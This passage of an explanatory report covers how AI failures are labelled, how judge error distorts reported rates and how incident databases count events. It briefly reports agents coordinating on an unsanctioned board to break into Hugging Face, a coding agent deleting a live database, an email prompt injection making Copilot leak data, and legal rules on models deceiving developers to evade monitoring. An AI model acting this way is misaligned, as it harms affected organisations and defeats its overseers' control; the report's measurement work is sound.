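A category with an ordinary name can also act as a catch-all. Only five of the 961 failures in the ProbeAgent comparison fitted none of the eight fixed categories, but "incomplete" could cover almost any task that an agent didn't finish. SABER's "incapable" class is also broad, since it combines unnecessary refusals with runs that got stuck.

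### Revising the categories or keeping the series

Revising a taxonomy makes it fit current failures better but can invalidate comparisons with earlier results. Suppose the evaluators of the invented agent give each failure one label, checking for harmful actions first. They then add a new category, "ignored a restriction", and check for it before everything else. If 15 failures move to the new category from harmful actions and 10 from tool errors, reported harmful actions fall from 80 to 65 without any change in the agent. In a multi-label scheme, adding the category would not change the other counts as long as their definitions stayed the same.

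Ashury-Tahan and colleagues offer both kinds of taxonomy for this reason. ErrorMap builds categories to fit a particular set of failures, which suits a developer looking for things to fix. ErrorAtlas uses the same categories across models and datasets, which makes results easier to compare and reproduce. The researchers plan to update ErrorAtlas periodically, so its results over time will still have breaks where the categories change.

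Evaluators can avoid some of the conflict with a two-level list, in which a few broad categories stay fixed and the narrower ones inside them can be revised. In the invented set, the 60 parsing errors and 50 wrong tool calls still add up to 110 tool or format errors, so the old series can continue. This works only if each new subcategory stays within one broad category and evaluators know how many runs have faults in more than one subcategory.

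If a broad category has to change, evaluators can relabel old transcripts under the new list of categories or label one set of runs under both lists. Either approach shows how much of a change in the rates comes from the new definitions. Both take extra work and require saved transcripts.

It also helps to decide in advance when to split a category. Pitre and colleagues divided any narrow category with more than 600 distinct descriptions, including the one for groups that agreed too early. A fixed threshold like this gives evaluators less freedom to split a category just because its failure rate looks bad.

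## How reliably judges apply the categories

The worked examples so far have assumed that the judge's flags are correct, but two judges using the same categories can flag different faults in the same transcript. Researchers test for this by having several judges label the same cases and measuring how often they agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of cases on which two judges agree can be misleading when a category is rare. In the invented set, 80 of 1,000 runs contain a harmful action. A judge that flagged none of them would still agree with a perfect judge on 92% of the runs.

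Kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, meaning the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own overall rate of "yes" answers but gave them out at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that never flags anything, chance agreement is also 92%, so kappa is 0.

The next table comes from Beesetty's study of mathematics errors. The model judge and human readers both decided whether each of 142 wrong answers showed Compositional Collapse (noticing part of a problem, then mishandling it).

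| | Human: Collapse | Human: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Judge: Collapse** | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| **Judge: not Collapse** | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| **Total** | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. Chance agreement is (94/142 × 52/142) + (48/142 × 90/142), or 45.7%. Kappa is therefore 0.093, barely above chance.

### Agreement on answers but not on causes

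The humans were native speakers of the study's 11 languages, one per language. They read 179 transcripts along with the questions and reference answers, but did not see the judge's verdicts or the name of the category. For each transcript, they said whether the final answer was correct and, if it was wrong, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

Beesetty also had two other language models judge the same transcripts. The table shows each rater's agreement (kappa) with the original judge, Claude Sonnet 5.

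| Rater | Is the answer correct? | Is the failure Collapse? |
|---|---:|---:|
| Native speakers | 0.932 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.917 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32b | 0.854 | 0.049 |

The native speakers and the judge disagreed about whether an answer was correct in only four cases, all involving cut-off transcripts. The raters could evidently read the material and do the task, but they did not assign the same failures to the Collapse category.

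DeepSeek's 0.348 is weak support for the judge, because DeepSeek agreed with the native speakers no better than the judge did, and two models can differ from human readers in the same ways.

Either the Collapse category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or the judge applied it differently from people. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 wrong answers. These readers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two sets of human labels agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while each set's kappa with the judge was below 0.1. Over all 142 answers, the kappa between the two human sets is 0.650 if the unclear answers count as "not Collapse" and 0.467 if they count as Collapse.

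### The same model with different instructions

The judge and the humans had worked from different instructions:

- The judge's definition covered details that a model "noticed or invented", while the human version covered only details it noticed.
- The judge searched every transcript for evidence of every category. The humans answered one yes-or-no question, and only about wrong answers.
- The humans saw an example of the fault, but the judge did not.
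- The judge's instructions told it to assess the transcript against the reference answer.

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the human readers' instructions word for word. Its kappa with the second group of readers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers that both groups and the model could classify, close to the 0.659 between the two groups. The model labeled 44.3% of answers Collapse, which was also close to the readers' rate. However, its kappa with its own earlier verdicts was only 0.197.

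The category was therefore usable, and the original instructions caused most of the disagreement. If Beesetty had stopped after the first group of readers, Collapse would have seemed too vague to measure. The experiment changed all four features of the instructions at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Both groups also saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the category.

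How closely a judge appears to agree with humans also depends on which cases the humans review. In an early sample covering six languages, the judge's Collapse rate (62.1%) was close to the humans' (58.6%). These first reviews covered the languages in which the models did best, and the large differences between the judge and the humans appeared only when reviews for the other languages arrived.

### A missing phrase in two translations

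Some of the apparent Collapse came from faulty test questions. In one group of problems, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". All 702 of his puppies count as spotted, which brings the total to 801 of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", so only 99 of the 900 puppies are known to have spots, and the answer that fits the text is 11%.

All 12 models scored zero on these problems in both languages. The judge, which had the reference answer of 89%, labelled 27 of the 32 sampled failures as Collapse, which would mean that the models' answers first took account of Ibrahim's puppies and then left out their spots. One group of native speakers found Collapse in four of the 32 failures, and the other found it in eight. One reader noted, unprompted, that the question never mentioned the spots.

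Beesetty had already found other errors by comparing the numbers across translations. That check missed the problem with the puppies because every number was still there. The problem was discovered only when the judge and the humans disagreed about this group so often that the questions were worth reading.

Over the whole sample, the judge found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of readers did. Excluding this group of problems lowered the ratio to 1.17, but kappa was still only 0.180. So a developer looking for a fix in the transcripts the judge flagged would still be reading different cases from the ones the human readers picked.

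### How judge errors change a reported rate

Kappa measures disagreement without showing whether a judge flags too much or too little. For that, evaluators need two error terms. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-failures that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the resulting formula:

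expected reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% checks the invented runs for harmful actions. It flags 72 of the 80 harmful runs and 46 of the 920 others. The reported rate is 11.8% instead of 8.0%, although the judge classifies 94.6% of the runs correctly.

This judge overstates the failure rate because harmful runs are rare, so it has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a real failure. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the true failure rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out. It is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), or 33% for this judge. The judge reports too many failures when the true rate is below 33% and too few when it is above.

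Judge errors can also make two equally safe systems appear to differ in safety. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed against both systems at a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Given these values, each reported success rate is consistent with only one pair of false positive and false negative rates.

| System | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Reported rate |
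|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

System B looks 14 percentage points less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, so publishing its accuracy on each would not reveal the problem.

Judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% against 40%. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

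In Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight judges, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 attacks on Llama 2 that the human annotator labeled successful, but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3. If the annotator's labels are correct, the classifier's true positive rate was therefore 77% on Llama 2 and 38% on Llama 3.

### Correcting the rate

If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate. The formula above can be rewritten as

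reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Subtracting the FPR and dividing by TPR − FPR gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. The judge's TPR has to be higher than its FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, since otherwise its flags are no better than guesses.

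*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. To use it, evaluators label a validation sample by hand, run the judge on the same cases and count its errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from scientific peer reviews as similar or dissimilar. In the validation sample, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these error rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, stating their assumption that the rates were the same across all of them.

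### When the correction fails

That assumption is risky when evaluators compare systems. Suppose they pool the validation data for systems A and B and use the average TPR of 0.83 and FPR of 0.23 for both. The corrected rates are 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. The false gap grows from 14 points to 23 because the correction divides it by 0.60.

The same thing happens with the HarmBench counts, where the raw success rates were 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. Correcting both with pooled error rates gives 6.9% and 2.4%, while the annotator found 4.2% and 5.0%. The correction brings the average of the two models close to the annotator's but makes the comparison between them less accurate.

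*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a larger reversal on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero.

Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by the difference between the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so it magnifies every error in the validation sample.

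Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it, with smaller adjustments for worse judges. For the biology questions, PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated the gap, at 14.9 points.

A small validation sample can make the corrected rate inaccurate even when the judge is good. If the evaluators of the invented agent check the judge on 40 harmless runs, they should expect two false alarms but could easily see one or four. With the TPR known to be 90%, the corrected rate of harmful actions would be 10.6% after one false alarm and 2.3% after four, compared with a true rate of 8.0%.

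Lee and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. When the test set is very large and the true failure rate is p, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[(1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR) / m₁] / (TPR − FPR)

Here m₀ is the number of non-failures in the validation sample and m₁ the number of failures. When failures are rare, the first term dominates, so evaluators should spend most of their labelling effort on non-failures. In the invented example, 40 harmless runs give a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. Reducing that to ±1 point would take about 2,100 harmless runs, so labelling all 1,000 test runs by hand would be less work.

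When a judge misses most failures, a reported failure rate of zero is weak evidence that the system is safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in customer transactions. The judge reported no failures in one set of conversations, and the correction can't recover a useful estimate from zero.

The correction also needs an agreed definition of failure, because TPR and FPR can't be calculated until someone decides which cases are real failures. Reviewers who disagree about whether a joking answer counts as harmful will calculate different error rates for the same judge. If the judge and the reviewers use different definitions, the correction estimates the rate under the reviewers' definition. Applied to Beesetty's original judge, it would estimate how often models drop details they noticed, and would exclude the invented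 details that the judge was told to count.

### Rare and catch-all categories

False alarms distort small categories the most. Suppose ten of 1,000 failures belong to a rare category, and a judge mistakenly puts 2% of the others there. Even if the judge identifies all ten real cases, about 20 of the 30 cases in the category would be wrong.

*LinAlg-Bench*, the benchmark of matrix calculations, gives agreement figures for individual categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the first error in each failed answer. A second call to the same model received the label and the answer, but not the reasoning behind the label, and either confirmed or changed the label. The table gives the share of labels the second call confirmed at each matrix size, for the five largest categories and four smaller ones. A dash means there were no labels to check.

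| Category | Failures in the final count | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abandoned or invented calculation | 436 | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Sign error | 270 | 100% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Arithmetic error | 223 | 82.9% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Misread input | 70 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| Wrong method | 59 | 100% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Cut-off response | 21 | 100% | 83.3% | 63.6% |
| Other | 21 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
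| Endless repetition | 16 | – | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed-up variables | 2 | – | 20% | 0% |

The second call never confirmed more than half of the "other" labels. A judge has to rule out every other category before using "other", so a mistake about any of them can wrongly put a failure in "other" or keep it out. Percentages for the smallest categories may rest on only a few labels, which helps explain how agreement on endless repetition could fall from 100% to 0%.

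A high overall agreement rate can hide errors in rare categories. The researchers labelled 593 failures by hand, and the automated labels matched theirs in 92.6% of cases. But the "other" category makes up less than 2% of all failures, so the judge could mislabel every one of them with little effect on the overall rate.

At each matrix size, the researchers excluded categories in which the second call confirmed less than 70% of the labels. They said this affected 42 failures, or 3.6% of the total. However, they kept arithmetic errors at 4×4, and misread inputs and wrong methods at 5×5, though all three were below 70%. Applying the rule to these would remove another 164 failures, or 14.2%.

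The benchmark's main finding is better supported. Abandoned or invented calculations rose from 17.0% of failures on 3×3 matrices to 47.1% on 5×5 matrices, and the second call confirmed more than 92% of those labels at every size. However, the same model was checking its own labels, and the paper doesn't break down agreement with human labels by category.

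## What public incident databases count

A safety evaluation has a known number of runs, so evaluators can calculate a failure rate, even if the judge's errors make it uncertain. Public databases of AI incidents mostly cover events outside testing, where nobody knows how often people used the same systems without trouble. Their totals depend on what journalists write about, what editors count as harm, how they group events into records, and which category they choose.

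### From news report to incident record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive built from news articles, court filings and other documents that people submit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls each document a report. An incident is the database's record of a specific event, and it can have many reports. Before creating an incident, an editor checks that the event did harm or nearly did, and that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Later articles about the same event go into the existing record, as do lawsuits and recalls that follow from it.

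*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) had received 5,866 submissions and recorded 1,460 incidents. Counting submissions instead of incidents would roughly quadruple the total.

The OECD runs a largely automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They classify a summary of the event first, then each article, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. If the summary is labelled an incident but two of the three articles are labelled hazards, the event is recorded as a hazard. Its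 class can therefore depend on which articles the news service collected.

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an investigation a month later, AIID editors would add the regulator's notice to the original record, but AIM might create a second one. AIM compares new events with similar existing records and can merge them, but Mengesha and colleagues still found many duplicates.

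The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository takes public submissions too, and reviewers check them before publication. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's records by risk, cause and severity, and collects no incidents of its own.

| Database | Size | Who decides what to record |
|---|---:|---|
| AIID | 1,460 incidents | Human editors |
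| AIM | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Language models |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 entries | Human reviewers |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 incidents | AIID editors; a language model adds categories |

The AIID and AIM totals come from Mengesha and colleagues. The AIAAIC figure is the number of entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) took from that repository. The tracker's total comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* as of November 2026. It is higher than the AIID total above it because the AIID had grown in the meantime.

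AIM lists 6.3 times as many incidents as the AIID, but its total includes duplicates and articles about general patterns, and the two databases define an incident differently. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that the AIID misses five out of every six incidents.

Combining databases creates further duplicates. Popchanovska and colleagues pooled 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM to study how organisations respond to incidents. They used one article per entry but didn't remove incidents that appeared in more than one database, so a single event could count three times. AIM supplied 72% of the entries, so percentages for the whole pool mostly reflect how AIM collects news.

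### Near misses and hazards

The AIID defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. AIM counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, directly or indirectly. It records events that could plausibly lead to harm separately as hazards.

The AIID defines near harms more narrowly than AIM defines hazards. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm only when a chain of events could readily have caused harm and something outside the system stopped it. The first two robot examples in the table below are theirs. The AIM column applies the OECD's definitions to the same events.

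| Event | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| A robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down | Usually neither harm nor near harm | Probably a hazard |
| A robot injures a worker | Incident | Incident |

AIM's incident count leaves out near misses that the AIID includes, while its combined count of incidents and hazards includes many events that the AIID would exclude. The AIID also has a class called "issues" for harm that hasn't yet occurred or been detected, such as a newly discovered weakness in a type of model.

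Near misses could make up a large part of some totals. In an early annotated sample of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. A database limited to actual harm would have included between 41 and 85 of them, depending on how many of the unclear cases had caused harm.

AIAAIC's definition covers public events that cause or could cause harm, and the repository also accepts controversies. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) judged that three of the six entries they examined might not qualify as incidents elsewhere. Two were about companies using other people's images or videos to train AI models. The third, about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions, didn't meet the OECD definition.

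A stricter definition can change which sectors seem to have the most incidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US research group, annotated part of the AI Incident Database (AIID) using its own definition of AI harm. An incident qualifies only if an identifiable person, organisation or other entity experienced harm, or the potential for it, directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* give sector counts with and without this requirement.

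| Sector | All annotated incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |

Arts and entertainment drops from second to third, behind transportation. Law enforcement keeps 14 of its 16 incidents, but education keeps only six of 15. Someone comparing education in one database with law enforcement in another could easily mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in risk.

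Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that there was no consensus on the definition of an incident as of July 2025. Their own definition includes near misses. Recording near misses helps prevent accidents because they reveal dangers before anyone gets hurt. But they are harder to count consistently, since an editor has to judge what would have happened otherwise.

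### What the law makes reportable

Laws use narrower definitions, because these decide when a company has to file a report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
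- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadline is two days for the infrastructure category, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Near misses don't count, so the case of the robot that a worker stopped in time would not be reportable.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

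- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

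Only the last category can apply before any harm occurs. A developer might have to report that a model deceived it to escape monitoring, even if nobody was hurt. The first category would not cover a theft of the model's weights that led to no death or injury. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts the same definition.

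These reports may never reach the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that California's law doesn't require public disclosure and that EU authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports they receive.

### One event, many possible counts

Even when everyone agrees that an event qualifies, the count depends on the unit used. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The break-in can therefore count as one incident, about 700 agents that took part, or about 1,200 agents that communicated.

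Under the AIID's guidelines, editors can record a coordinated operation with the same actors, tools and targets as a single incident. They may also create a separate record for part of the operation if it has, for example, its own victim or consequence that is useful to look up, so a large operation could count as more than one incident. They are not supposed to create a record for every post or target.

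The unit of counting can also reverse a trend. Suppose there is one attack by 700 agents in one year and three attacks by one agent each in the next. The number of incidents triples, while the number of attacking agents falls from 700 to three. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only one leaves out most of what changed.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues give a detailed example of how these choices affect a trend. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how many times a year the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They searched the AIID and AIM for matching entries, then used other sources to estimate how many such conversations took place.

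| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harm count in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual AIM cases, without duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

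The AIID entries increase sixfold, but the 12 entries for 2025 differ in kind. Six describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three are composites that describe a general pattern or a large group of cases rather than one event.

The harm count rises much more steeply because a language model estimated how many harmful instances each entry described. Two composite entries account for nearly all of the 2025 figure. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. The OpenAI figure seems out of place in a harm count because it counts people who may need help, whether or not the chatbot responded badly. Without the composite entries and safety tests, the AIID shows two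 individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025.

AIM's raw count rises almost tenfold, but removing duplicates and composites by hand leaves one case in 2024 and three in 2025. With numbers this small, a threefold increase is weak evidence of a trend. The rise in the raw count mostly reflects far more coverage of the subject.

### Why these counts are not rates

A rate needs a measure of exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. Here the exposure is the number of conversations in which someone sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The relation is

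recorded cases = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

The number of recorded cases can rise because chatbots have more users, because each conversation has become more dangerous, or because journalists are reporting more of the harm that occurs. Readers can't tell from the count alone which of these caused the rise.

To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's October 2025 report that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to their estimate of weekly US users across all chatbots, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Based on OpenAI's test results, they then assumed that chatbots responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

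On these estimates, harm per exposed conversation fell from 60% in 2024 (2.4 million of 4 million) to about 33% in 2025 (4 million of 12 million). The number of harmful responses still rose by about two thirds, because the number of exposed conversations tripled. Someone choosing a chatbot would care about the fall, while a public health agency would also need to know about the rise.

The estimated improvement depends heavily on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues apply to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI also described the test conversations as challenging, so the 60% figure may be too high for typical conversations. The improvement may not apply to platforms where users talk to invented characters, which are popular with teenagers. The researchers rate their confidence as medium. When they simulated the uncertainty, 58.6% of the results showed exposure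 rising and harm per exposure falling. In 9.8%, both rose, and the other 31.6% could not be clearly classified.

The share of harms that gets recorded can also change over time. TIME reported in January 2026 that AIID incident reports had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because of growing media attention. Agarwal and Nene found that four named volunteers had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents by May 2024. If one of them had stopped, the count might have fallen without AI becoming any safer.

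In May 2024, the AI Incident Database (AIID) listed 39 incidents with Tesla as the deployer and 12 with Cruise, a robotaxi company with far fewer vehicles on the road. Without the number of miles driven, these counts can't show which company's systems were safer. Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure. They also warn that merging two names for the same company can change its total even when no new incident has occurred.

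Reporting incidents as percentages of the total doesn't solve this problem. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides AIM's records into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares measure media attention rather than how often people come to harm.

### Sorting incidents by cause or by harm

An incident's category in a database depends on whether the taxonomy describes causes or harms. Suppose a scammer clones a person's voice and persuades a relative to send money. This would count as intentional human misuse in a taxonomy of causes and as financial loss in a taxonomy of harms. Sidhu and colleagues argue that the two kinds of taxonomy help answer different questions and that a database can use both. The AIID hosts several taxonomies, but none covers all its incidents.

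The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the AI Incident Database's records by intent and by domain. An older version classed 51% of incidents as intentional and put 426 in a domain called "malicious actors". Of those 426, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The tracker's domains are supposed to describe areas of risk, but this one is named after the people responsible. A fake video that spreads hatred against a minority could therefore go there or under "discrimination and toxicity".

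The tracker gives each incident only one domain, even when several fit. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) confirms that the models had to select a single category within each taxonomy, and suggests that future versions could instead score how relevant each of the seven domains is. But the tracker rates severity separately for ten types of harm, so an incident can count under several.

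The same update tested how reliably people and models apply these categories. Two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. After the researchers revised the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' final labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other on all five taxonomies. But the researchers had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, and changing one label could move some scores by ten percentage points. The result is encouraging for large-scale classification, but counts of severe incidents remain uncertain.

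As in the UniACE results, a category can look less common than it is when it is reported as a share of labels. Popchanovska and colleagues added new categories, including legal action, compensation and denial, to an existing list of responses to incidents. The new categories and subcategories account for 36.9% of all labels in the AIID, but in each of the three databases, between 76.9% and 80.5% of the classified entries have at least one of these new labels.

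Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate events involving AI agents for *The Agent Incident Registry* and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. They classified the mechanism of each failure using a list of risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. A record can have several mechanisms, and the first one listed becomes the primary label. They marked 36 records as outside the list's scope instead of forcing them into a category or putting them under "other".

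The registry also separates actual harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong. In one record of actual harm, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database. In a record of a demonstration, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed. The share of records with actual harm depends on which records the calculation includes.

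| Records included | Number | Actual harm | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |
| The agent itself acted | 380 | 124 | 33% |
| Generative AI systems | 441 | 140 | 32% |
| Generative AI systems that acted | 336 | 81 | 24% |
| The same, without the ten largest sources | 166 | 67 | 40% |

The variation comes mainly from how each event became public. Actual harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks observed in real use and failures with no attacker, but in only five of the 285 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers published another 200 demonstrations that harmed nobody, the overall share of records involving harm would fall from 38% to 27%, even though the number of harmful events would still be 184.

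## How to compare rates from different evaluations

A gap between two published failure rates can come from differences between the systems, the evaluators' choices, or both. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities the rates are meant to measure can be meaningfully compared. Measurement validity means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. They note that their argument also applies to other evaluations of generative AI.

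Their example of incoherence is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger trial would shrink the margin of error, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Accuracy isn't enough either. A judge that perfectly detects whether a response contains the word "hibiscus" would produce a rate that is useless as a measure of safety.

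For failure rates, the two conditions suggest the following order of work:

1. Match the unit and the denominator.
2. Match the criterion for failure.
3. Recover the evidence flags, or work out bounds for them.
4. Map both taxonomies to a common, coarser set of categories.
5. Treat unlabelled cases the same way in both evaluations.
6. Compare the rates along with their uncertainty.

The order of the steps matters because later steps can't correct an earlier mismatch. Even careful mapping of the categories won't make two rates comparable if one report counts runs and the other counts attack goals.

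### Matching units and criteria

Readers can use the identities in the first section to convert between denominators if a report gives the overall failure rate. For shares of labels, like those of Zhu and colleagues, they also need the average number of labels per failure.

Converting between single-attempt and best-of-many rates requires results for each request, because very different patterns across requests can produce the same average. Adjustments like this often depend on detailed logs, and Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

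They recommend that researchers define the quantity in advance with a threat model, which states what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and what resources the attacker has. Readers can then see whether two studies were designed to measure the same thing.

The criterion for failure is harder to convert. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that judges often mix. If both sets of transcripts are available, the simplest solution is to run one judge with one criterion over all of them.

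Without transcripts, rates can sometimes be compared when one criterion is stricter than the other. Suppose one agent attempts a harmful action in 8.0% of runs, and a second agent causes damage in 6.0%. Every damaging run includes an attempt, so the second agent's attempt rate is at least 6.0%, but it may well exceed 8.0%, and the reader can't tell which agent attempts harm more often. If the second agent caused damage in 9.0% of runs, its attempt rate would have to be higher than the first agent's.

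### When only single-label counts are available

Many reports give one label per failure and omit the flags. If they state the precedence rule, readers can still work out a range for each any-evidence count. The minimum is the number of failures labeled with that category, and the maximum adds every failure labeled with a higher-ranked category, since any of those could also contain the lower-ranked fault.

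Suppose two reports classify failures in the invented set of 1,000 runs. The harm-first report checks for harmful actions, then false reports, then tool errors. The tools-first report uses the opposite order. Both put ten failures with no flag in a catch-all class.

| Category | Labels, harm first | Possible any-evidence count | Labels, tools first | Possible any-evidence count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
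| Harmful action | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30–190 |
| False report | 60 | 60–140 | 50 | 50–160 |
| Tool or format error | 50 | 50–190 | 110 | 110 |

The reported harmful-action rates of 8.0% and 3.0% don't establish a difference, even for a reader who doesn't know that both reports describe the same runs, because the tools-first count could be anything from 30 to 190, which includes 80.

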